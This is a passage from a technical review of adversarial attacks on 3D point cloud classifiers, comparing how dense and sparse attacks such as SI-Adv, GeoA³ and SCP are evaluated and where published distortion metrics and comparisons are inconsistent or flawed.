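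The order is reversed on the measure Lou and colleagues designed for HiT-ADV. This measure compares how much curvature varies around each point before and after the attack. On PointNet, HiT-ADV scored 0.47, SI-Adv 1.46 and GeoA³ 1.71 (lower is better). Lou and colleagues don't report Chamfer distance in this comparison, although HiT-ADV's loss includes it.

The researchers also disagree about how the deformations look in pictures. Lou and colleagues consider them natural, whereas Chen and colleagues find them visible. Both could be right, since a deformation can look natural and still be visible.

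### The same attack in different papers

Published Chamfer distances for the same attack vary widely. These are all for PointNet on ModelNet40, in units of $10^{-4}$, with success rates of at least 99.8%.

| Attack | Huang and colleagues | Tang and colleagues, lattice paper | Chen and colleagues | Tang and colleagues, *Less Is More* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 7.00 | 7.16 | – | 26.58 |
| IFGM | 6.96 | 4.04 | – | 8.98 |
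| Xiang and colleagues | 3.25 | 6.12 | 4.60 | – |
| GeoA³ | – | 4.65 | 6.55 | 4.87 |
| SI-Adv | 2.15 | 2.77 | 3.72 | 2.86 |

SI-Adv has the lowest value in every column, but the rankings of the other attacks vary between papers. GeoA³ does better than Xiang and colleagues' attack in the lattice paper but worse in Chen and colleagues' test. IFGM does better than GeoA³ in the lattice paper but much worse in *Less Is More*, although both papers have the same lead author and report results with each attack tuned for maximum success. Tang and colleagues' paper on the point-to-surface field provides no independent check on the older attacks because it repeats the lattice paper's results for them.

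That rule doesn't determine how much distortion to report, because once a budget is large enough for 100% success, any larger budget also gives 100%. This matters less for attacks that limit their own distortion. GeoA³ searches for a suitable penalty and SI-Adv stops once the label is wrong, and their results on PointNet differ by only 3–5% between the lattice paper and *Less Is More*. PGD with an ordinary cross-entropy loss keeps moving the points after it has succeeded. In *Less Is More*, its $\ell_2$ norm stayed between 2.58 and 2.85 on all four networks and both datasets, which suggests that the distortion depended more on the settings than on how hard the network was to fool.

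The permitted movement also differed between papers. Huang and colleagues let no coordinate change by more than 0.16, so a point could move at most 0.277 and the squared Hausdorff distance could not exceed 0.077. In *Less Is More*, the squared Hausdorff distance for PGD averaged 0.108, so PGD must have had a looser limit there, unless the clouds were larger.

Step size affects distortion even when an attack stops at the first wrong label. Suppose the label changes once the points have moved 0.010. An attack with steps of 0.007 stops at 0.014, which roughly doubles the squared distance needed, and a single step of 0.07 multiplies it by 49. Chen and colleagues found that a larger initial step raised both success and Chamfer distance. On DGCNN, changing the denominator of WAAttack's weights from the $\ell_1$ norm to the largest entry, which also changes the effective step, raised the success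 rate from 64.1% to 99.7% and the Chamfer distance from 2.03 to 3.20.

Distortion figures also depend on the size of the object, since doubling all coordinates doubles the $\ell_2$ norm and quadruples the Chamfer and squared Hausdorff distances. Huang et al. and Chen et al. describe their clouds as scaled to a unit cube, while PointNet uses a sphere of radius 1. If the cube has sides of length 1, moving from the cube to the sphere multiplies squared distances by between 1.33 (for a cube-shaped object) and 4 (for a long, thin one). The unit cube description may be loose, because Huang et al. cite PointNet for their scaling. But scale alone can't explain why PGD's figure rose from 7.00 to 26.58, since SI-Adv's rose only from 2.15 to 2.86.

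Even a single paper can give two values for what appears to be the same attack. The lattice paper credits both "3d-Adv" and "C&W" to Xiang and colleagues, but lists Chamfer distances on PointNet of 6.12 for the first and 1.53 for the second. SubAttack with four subsets scores 2.89 on DGCNN in Chen and colleagues' main comparison and 2.10 in their test of different numbers of subsets.

Some comparisons also mix formulas. *Topo-ADV* reports reducing Chamfer distance from 0.32 for an earlier attack to 0.0024. A value of 0.32 would be more than a hundred times PGD's in *Less Is More*. If the earlier paper summed the squared distances over 1,024 points instead of averaging them, 0.32 corresponds to an ordinary $3.1\times10^{-4}$, and the apparent improvement would come only from the difference in formulas.

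Reported success rates against defences vary just as much. After outlier removal on PointNet, Huang and colleagues measured 97.4% for SI-Adv and 69.6% for GeoA³. Lou and colleagues, who tuned the attacks to succeed at least 96% of the time without a defence, measured 50.2% for SI-Adv and 18.8% for GeoA³.

### Running times

An attack's running time depends mostly on how many gradient steps it takes. Chen and colleagues measured 0.99 seconds for SI-Adv's 50 steps on PointNet. At that rate, 5,000 steps would take 99 seconds. GeoA³, GSDA and the attack of Xiang and colleagues normally run ten rounds of 500 steps, and they took 97, 100 and 94 seconds respectively. WAAttack took only 0.26 seconds, so it probably finishes well before its limit of 50 steps.

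Running times for the same attack differ between papers because researchers shorten the search. Xiang and colleagues' attack on PointNet took 94 seconds per cloud in Chen and colleagues' test but 4.94 in Huang and colleagues' test, where the Chamfer distance was still lower. PGD took 1.17 seconds in Huang and colleagues' test. *3D-ANC* runs GeoA³ for 150 steps (three rounds of 50) instead of 5,000, and gives Chamfer distance ten times its original weight.

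Neither Huang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues timed AOF. AOF runs 200 iterations and evaluates two losses in each, so at SI-Adv's speed it would take about 8 seconds per cloud on PointNet, plus the time to compute the frequencies.

On larger networks, the long searches become impractical. At the speeds Chen and colleagues reported on PCT, GeoA³ would take about 50 days to attack all 2,468 ModelNet40 test objects one after another, while WAAttack would take under three and a half hours.

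## Sparse attacks and why they are compared with dense ones, 2020–2026

WAAttack reduces distortion by moving insensitive points less. Sparse attacks go further and leave most points where they were. Their designers want to change less of the object and to make attacks that someone could carry out on a real one. Zhang and colleagues wrote that shifting every point, as their own 2019 attack did, is "hardly possible in practice". On a chair a metre tall, a dense shift of 0.01 means reshaping the whole surface by about 5 millimetres. In *Adversarial shape perturbations on 3D point clouds* (2019), Liu, Yu and Su add that preprocessing easily removes such small shifts. They propose changing the shape in a few places instead, which an attacker could do by 3D printing, by bending or breaking the object, or by attaching cheap material to it.

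The price is that each moved point has to move further. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss over the whole cloud and $g_S$ the part that belongs to a chosen set $S$ of points. To change the loss by a small amount $c$, the smallest possible shifts have the norms

$$\|\Delta\|_2=\frac{c}{\|g\|_2}\ \text{ if all points may move,}\qquad \|\Delta\|_2=\frac{c}{\|g_S\|_2}\ \text{ if only those in } S \text{ may.}$$

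In the previous section's example, 100 of 1,024 points have gradients ten times as long as the rest. An attack on 34 of these points needs 1.8 times the norm of the best dense attack, and it moves each of them 3.2 times as far as the dense attack does.

The sparsest attacks move only one point. Tan and Kotthaus (2021), in *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, estimated which point contributed most to the classification and moved it by gradient descent, adding random noise whenever progress stalled. The attack fooled PointNet 98.7% of the time, but the point ended up 0.845 from the original cloud on average, almost the object's radius. Outlier removal detected 98.6% of the attacks. On PointNet++ the average distance was 16.1, eight times the object's diameter. Scaling such a cloud to fit the unit sphere would shrink the object to about a sixteenth of its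 size.

Max pooling makes PointNet vulnerable to this attack because one extreme point can set the maximum for many features. When Tan and Kotthaus replaced the maximum in PointNet's last pooling layer with the median, the attack's success rate fell to 0.9%, but accuracy also fell from 87.1% to 74.5%.

### Choosing the points by optimisation

Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, made the number of moved points part of the objective. Each point has a shift $e_i$ and a switch $a_i$, which is 1 if the point moves and 0 if it stays:

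$$p'_i=p_i+a_ie_i,\qquad \min_{a,E}\;\lambda_1\sum_i a_i+\lambda_2D(P,P')+h(P').$$

The last term is the amount by which the true class's probability exceeds the highest probability among the other classes, or zero once the predicted label is wrong. There are more than $10^{66}$ ways to choose 36 points out of 1,024, so trying them all is impossible. Kim and colleagues instead let each switch take any value between 0 and 1, start it at random at either 0.0001 or 0.9999, and run 250 gradient steps. They then select every point whose switch is not exactly zero.

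Under this relaxation, the penalty can fall without any point dropping out, because halving a switch and doubling its shift halves the penalty on that switch but leaves the attacked cloud unchanged. The attack still turned off most of the switches, but the number of points it moved depended on the switches' starting values. On ScanObjectNN, it moved 37 points on average from the random start (90.2% success), 60 when all points started as selected (91.1%), and 29 when only PointNet's critical points did (88.0%). The attack therefore finds a small set of points, though not necessarily the smallest.

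On ModelNet40, the attack fooled PointNet 89.4% of the time by moving 36 points. About half of these points were critical points, and about 80% were either critical or among the five nearest neighbours of a critical point. PointNet++ and DGCNN were harder to fool. The attack had to move 59 points to reach a similar success rate on PointNet++. On DGCNN, it moved 107 points and succeeded only 62.2% of the time.

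Kim and colleagues also ran Xiang and colleagues' dense attack on PointNet. It moved 967 points, 27 times as many as the sparse attack, but its Chamfer distance was only 14% higher ($1.77\times10^{-4}$ against $1.55\times10^{-4}$). The sparse attack mostly concentrated the same distortion in fewer points. The dense attack succeeded 85.9% of the time, counting any wrong label as a success. Xiang and colleagues had reached 100% on the harder task of forcing a chosen label. The lower rate is probably because Kim and colleagues used 250 gradient steps per cloud, while Xiang and colleagues used up to 5,000.

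### Switching off whole blocks

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Shape Prior Guided Attack*, divide the space around the object into small blocks and try to leave most blocks unchanged. Their attack, SPGA, can move, add or delete points. Its objective includes the penalty

$$\Phi(\Delta)=\sum_b\|\Delta_b\|_2,$$

where $\Delta_b$ contains the changes in block $b$. Because the norms are not squared, the penalty keeps pulling on a block at full strength even when the block's changes are small. A squared penalty weakens as the changes shrink, so it rarely brings them to exactly zero. Another term penalises differences in movement between neighbouring positions, and a fixed limit applies to every coordinate.

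Shi and colleagues solve the problem by giving each requirement its own copy of the perturbation and pushing the copies to agree. One copy handles the coordinate limit, which only requires clipping. Another handles the block penalty. If the blocks don't overlap, that step has a simple solution:

$$y_b=\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{\tau}{\|c_b\|_2}\Big)\,c_b,$$

where $c_b$ is the block's current proposal and $\tau$ is a threshold. With $\tau=0.01$, a block with norm 0.008 becomes exactly zero, and one with norm 0.05 shrinks to 0.04. The main update averages the copies and takes a gradient step. This solver cut the time per cloud from 23.9 to 18.1 seconds.

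Shi and colleagues' SPGA changed fewer than 5% of the points. On PointNet it changed 4.36% on average, or about 90 of 2,048 points, compared with 7.64% for Xiang and colleagues' attack. The 7.64% figure can't be the share of points that Xiang and colleagues' shifting attack moves, since Kim and colleagues counted 94%. Shi and colleagues may have run the version that adds points, or ignored very small shifts.

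Sparse changes can survive outlier removal if they stay close to the surface. With this defence in place, SPGA succeeded against PointNet 87.5% of the time, compared with 64.8% for Tsai and colleagues' attack. But the shape attacks of Liu, Yu and Su reached 86.8%, so sparsity gave SPGA little advantage over them.

### How SCP selects points

SCP, the attack in *Less Is More*, looks for points that fool the network more effectively together than separately. Tang and colleagues argue that earlier sparse attacks treat each point's contribution as independent, although networks such as DGCNN combine the features of neighbouring points. The paper appeared as a preprint in December 2025 and in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026.

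The attack first selects the 256 points with the longest loss gradients. It then uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves as points move. Using 256 points instead of all 1,024 reduces the Hessian from $3{,}072^2$ entries, about 9.4 million, to a sixteenth as many.

Within these candidates, SCP builds a set for which the loss is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction in which the chosen points can move. This is the case when the Hessian for those points is positive definite (all its eigenvalues are positive). SCP adds one point at a time. If $A$ is the Hessian of the current set, $C$ is the $3\times3$ block of a new candidate, and $B$ contains the second derivatives that link the two, the enlarged matrix is

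$$H'=\begin{pmatrix}A&B\\B^{\top}&C\end{pmatrix}.$$

When $A$ is positive definite, $H'$ is positive definite exactly when the Schur complement $C-B^{\top}A^{-1}B$ is too. SCP can therefore check each candidate by finding the smallest eigenvalue of this $3\times3$ matrix instead of testing the whole of $H'$. It accepts the candidate if this eigenvalue exceeds $-10^{-6}$, a tolerance that allows for rounding errors and borderline points.

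Once the set is complete, SCP optimises the shifts of all the points in it together and keeps the other points fixed. It uses the procedure from Xiang and colleagues' attack, the oldest dense attack, including the search for the penalty weight.

Selecting from the full Hessian instead took about eight times as long and gave almost the same results. On PointNet, for example, both versions moved 34 points, with Chamfer distances of $0.746\times10^{-4}$ for the full Hessian and $0.741\times10^{-4}$ for the shortcut.

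### What the Hessian test measures

Tang and colleagues define cooperation by an inequality. For shifts $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_t$ of different points, and positive weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1, they require

$$L_{mis}\Big(P+\sum_i\alpha_i\Delta_i\Big)>\sum_i\alpha_i\,L_{mis}(P+\Delta_i),$$

and they state that strict convexity guarantees it. Strict convexity guarantees the opposite inequality. The sign in the definition is probably the mistake, because the attacker minimises $L_{mis}$ and so benefits when the loss of the combined move is lower.

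Even with the sign corrected, the inequality doesn't identify cooperation, because it compares partial moves made together with full moves made separately. Take two points that can each move along one line, by $u$ and $v$. To second order, the loss changes by

$$g_1u+g_2v+\tfrac12\big(au^2+2buv+cv^2\big).$$

Only the term $buv$ depends on both points. If $b=0$ and $a$ and $c$ are positive, the pair passes the Hessian test although the points don't interact. If $a=c=1$ and $b=-3$, moving both points by the same amount $u$ lowers the loss by an extra $3u^2$, which is strong cooperation. But the Schur complement is $c-b^2/a=-8$, so SCP rejects the pair. In general, $B^{\top}A^{-1}B$ is never negative, so interaction with the chosen points can only make a candidate less likely to pass.

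Apart from their alignment networks, PointNet and DGCNN consist of linear steps, ReLUs and maxima, so their class scores are piecewise linear in the coordinates, and any curvature within a piece must come from the loss function. Tang and colleagues give negative cross-entropy as an example of their loss, but it never curves upwards where the scores are linear, so strictly no point would pass the test. SCP still found 62 points on average on DGCNN, which the tolerance, the alignment networks or a different loss could explain.

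SCP may still select good points, since the gradient screening already picks sensitive ones and joint optimisation accounts for any interaction between them. Running the same optimisation on the 34 points with the longest gradients, or on 34 random points from the 256, would have shown how much the Hessian test adds, but Tang and colleagues report neither experiment.

### Fewer points, longer moves

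Tang and colleagues also limited the size of the set. The table shows the results for PointNet on ModelNet40, with squared Hausdorff distances in units of $10^{-2}$. The last column is the root-mean-square shift of the moved points, calculated as the $\ell_2$ norm divided by the square root of their number.

| Points moved | Success | Hausdorff | $\ell_2$ norm | Shift per moved point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
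| 2 | 87.8% | 6.06 | 0.449 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 98.0% | 2.68 | 0.440 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 98.7% | 1.92 | 0.443 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 99.2% | 0.91 | 0.476 | 0.11 |
| 34 (average, no limit) | 100% | 0.32 | 0.521 | 0.09 |

Moving two points is often enough, but each has to move about as far as the spike in the first section. The total $\ell_2$ norm changes little between rows, so the number of points mainly determines how widely the attack spreads the movement.

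SCP looks much better than other sparse attacks. On DGCNN, the attack of Kim and colleagues succeeded 73.6% of the time and moved 138 points, while SCP always succeeded and moved 62. On the point transformer, the attack of Kim and colleagues succeeded 54.7% of the time and moved 207 points, while SCP again always succeeded and moved 52. However, Tang and colleagues tuned SCP for maximum success but ran the older sparse attacks with their original settings. The attack of Kim and colleagues uses 250 steps with fixed weights, while SCP uses 5,000 steps and a separate search for each cloud.

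For PointNet, the results for Kim and colleagues' attack exactly match those in their own paper on both datasets. Their reported distances appear to be squared, although their formulas don't square them. If they weren't squared, comparing them with SCP's squared values would be meaningless. Four of their other baselines have Hausdorff distances of almost exactly 0.0025, the square of 0.05, which was the per-point step in Liu, Yu and Su's gradient attack.

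### A patch on a printed object

For the physical test, Tang and colleagues restricted SCP to points close together. They rebuilt a surface from the attacked cloud, 3D-printed the altered region as a separate patch and attached it to a printed copy of the clean object. They then scanned the result and sampled a new point cloud. PointNet classified the clean objects correctly but misclassified the patched ones.

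An attacker could attach such a patch to an existing object, whereas Tsai and colleagues and Wen and colleagues had to reprint the whole object. Unlike the two older papers, Tang and colleagues' paper doesn't give the number of trials or the success rate. It also doesn't report how many points the patches changed or how far the points moved. The distortion measured in the digital tests doesn't apply to the patches, because the digital attacks could choose points anywhere on the object.

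### Results against dense attacks

SCP and the five dense attacks all succeeded on every cloud. The table compares SCP with whichever dense attack scored lowest on each measure. Chamfer distances are in units of $10^{-4}$ and Hausdorff distances in units of $10^{-2}$.

| Victim model and dataset | Points moved, SCP | Chamfer, SCP | Chamfer, lowest dense | Hausdorff, SCP | Hausdorff, lowest dense | $\ell_2$, SCP | $\ell_2$, lowest dense |
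|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, ModelNet40 | 34 | 0.74 | 2.86 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.521 | 0.779 |
| DGCNN, ModelNet40 | 62 | 1.06 | 8.91 | 0.84 | 1.25 | 1.378 | 1.348 |
| Point transformer, ModelNet40 | 52 | 1.01 | 7.54 | 0.88 | 1.16 | 0.795 | 0.973 |
| Mamba3D, ModelNet40 | 49 | 0.83 | 5.69 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 1.010 | 0.854 |
| PointNet, ScanObjectNN | 32 | 0.93 | 1.12 | 0.42 | 0.03 (probably 0.3) | 0.665 | 0.400 |
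| DGCNN, ScanObjectNN | 60 | 1.68 | 3.01 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.691 | 0.752 |
| Point transformer, ScanObjectNN | 53 | 0.42 | 2.78 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.366 | 0.819 |
| Mamba3D, ScanObjectNN | 51 | 0.68 | 2.84 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.879 | 0.868 |

On ModelNet40, SCP moved 17 to 30 times fewer points than the dense attacks. The paper describes the difference as "two orders of magnitude", which would be a factor of 100. Among the dense attacks, IFGM moved the fewest points, with 670 on PointNet, where many points have zero gradients.

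SCP has the lowest Chamfer distance in all eight rows, and also the lowest curvature change and earth mover's distance. A dense attack has a lower Hausdorff distance than SCP in five rows and a lower $\ell_2$ norm in four. Results for geometric regularity are also mixed. On DGCNN with ModelNet40, SI-Adv, a dense attack, scored 0.136 and SCP scored 0.150, so SI-Adv left a smoother surface at its roughest point.

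SCP moves individual points much further than a dense attack does. On DGCNN with ModelNet40, the root-mean-square shift per moved point was $1.378/\sqrt{62}\approx0.18$ for SCP and $1.348/\sqrt{1024}\approx0.04$ for SI-Adv. Yet the largest distance from an SCP point to its nearest original point was only about 0.09. Many of the moved points must have ended up close to other points' original positions, and such moves add little to the Chamfer distance.

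A point that slides 0.18 along the surface of the example sphere ends up about 0.055 from the nearest original position on average, so its squared distance to the original cloud is far smaller than its squared shift. The points that SCP leaves in place add nothing to the Chamfer distance unless a neighbour's new position changes their nearest match. This helps to explain how SCP could have a slightly higher $\ell_2$ norm than SI-Adv but only an eighth of its Chamfer distance.

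Tang and colleagues did not run a human study or test against outlier removal. The lack of an outlier-removal test matters more for a sparse attack, because a defence that deletes 10% of the points could remove every point that SCP moved.

### Why researchers use dense baselines

Dense attacks show how often a classifier can be fooled when sparsity is not required. The sparse attack of Kim and colleagues fooled DGCNN on only 62.2% of clouds. A dense attack that reached 100% would show that the remaining clouds were hard to attack only with few points. If both kinds of attack reach the same success rate, the difference in their distortion indicates how much distortion the restriction to a few points adds.

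Dense attacks are also practical to compare against. Huang and colleagues have published code for SI-Adv, and Chen and colleagues for WAAttack, so other researchers can easily run these attacks. Shi and colleagues left Kim and colleagues' attack out of their comparison because its code was not public. Tang and colleagues discuss SPGA but don't include it in their experiments. Dense attacks provide a common reference for sparse attacks that nobody has compared with each other.

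### Every sparse attack is also a permitted dense attack

A dense attack may move every point, but it doesn't have to. If $\mathcal S_k$ is the set of all shifts that move at most $k$ points, then for any objective $F$,

$$\min_{\Delta}F(\Delta)\;\le\;\min_{\Delta\in\mathcal S_k}F(\Delta).$$

The minimum on the left is taken over every cloud that a sparse attack could produce, and many more, so the best dense attack can't be worse than the best sparse one on the same objective. When SCP beats a dense attack on Chamfer distance, the dense attack either wasn't minimising Chamfer distance, had constraints that excluded SCP's solution, or used an optimiser that failed to find a solution as good.

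Researchers use similar reasoning to find faulty experiments. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes confirming that a larger perturbation budget always raises an attack's success rate. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), an iterative attack that does less damage than a single-step one may be badly calibrated. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that, in the evaluation of a defence called SABRE, a classifier was more accurate under 100 steps of PGD than under one gradient step. A restricted attack that causes less distortion than an unrestricted one is a similar warning sign.

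None of the five dense attacks minimises Chamfer distance alone. Only GeoA³ penalises it at all, together with Hausdorff distance and curvature change.

Sparsity can also help the optimiser's search, even though it can't improve the best possible result. Adam's first step changes every coordinate that has a gradient by about the learning rate, however small the gradient is. With a learning rate of 0.01 and gradients at every point, that step alone produces a Chamfer distance of about $6\times10^{-4}$, eight times SCP's final value on PointNet. The penalty then has to move about a thousand points back, but the gradient of a squared distance is almost zero when a point is close to its original position. SCP avoids this problem by fixing most points' perturbations at zero from the start.

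In one of SCP's experiments, letting the attack move more points led to a larger $\ell_2$ norm. On ScanObjectNN with PointNet, raising the number of points from 20 to about 30 increased success only from 99.96% to 100%, but the norm rose from 0.489 to 0.665. If the larger set contained the same 20 points, as SCP's step-by-step selection implies, the attack could have reproduced nearly all the smaller shifts. Hausdorff distance fell at the same time, so the optimiser was probably trading one measure for the other. The paper doesn't specify which distance SCP penalises.

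Other experiments also suggest that dense attacks can do better than these baselines. Xiang and colleagues' targeted attacks on PointNet had an average $\ell_2$ norm of 0.30, compared with 0.521 for SCP's untargeted attacks, though Xiang and colleagues used fewer classes. On DGCNN, WAAttack succeeded 99.7% of the time with a norm of 0.33, about a quarter of SCP's. However, its Chamfer distance was three times SCP's, so SCP may have an advantage over existing dense attacks on that measure.

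### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would measure distortion at equal success rates on the same clouds. Otherwise, an attack that fails on difficult objects gets a lower average distortion, because the average excludes those objects. Tang and colleagues meet this condition in their dense comparison, where every attack reached 100% success, but not in their sparse one.

Attacks with the same success rate may still have been tuned unequally. Each attack should have the same number of gradient steps and the same chance to reduce its distortion after succeeding. Each should also minimise the distance used to compare them, and that distance should be calculated with the same formula for all. If the comparison covers several distances, each attack needs a separate run for each distance.

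The dense baselines should include strong recent attacks such as WAAttack and SubAttack. The most informative baseline would be SCP without its selection step, which is Xiang and colleagues' optimisation on all 1,024 points with the same penalty. Tang and colleagues leave this baseline out of their dense comparison. Repeating the attack with 2, 34, 256 and 1,024 points would show how distortion changes with the number of points the attacker can perturb.

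A researcher could also start a dense attack from SCP's finished cloud, let the remaining points move and keep the best successful result. This attack could never do worse than SCP on the chosen distance, and any improvement would be a lower bound on the extra distance caused by moving so few points.
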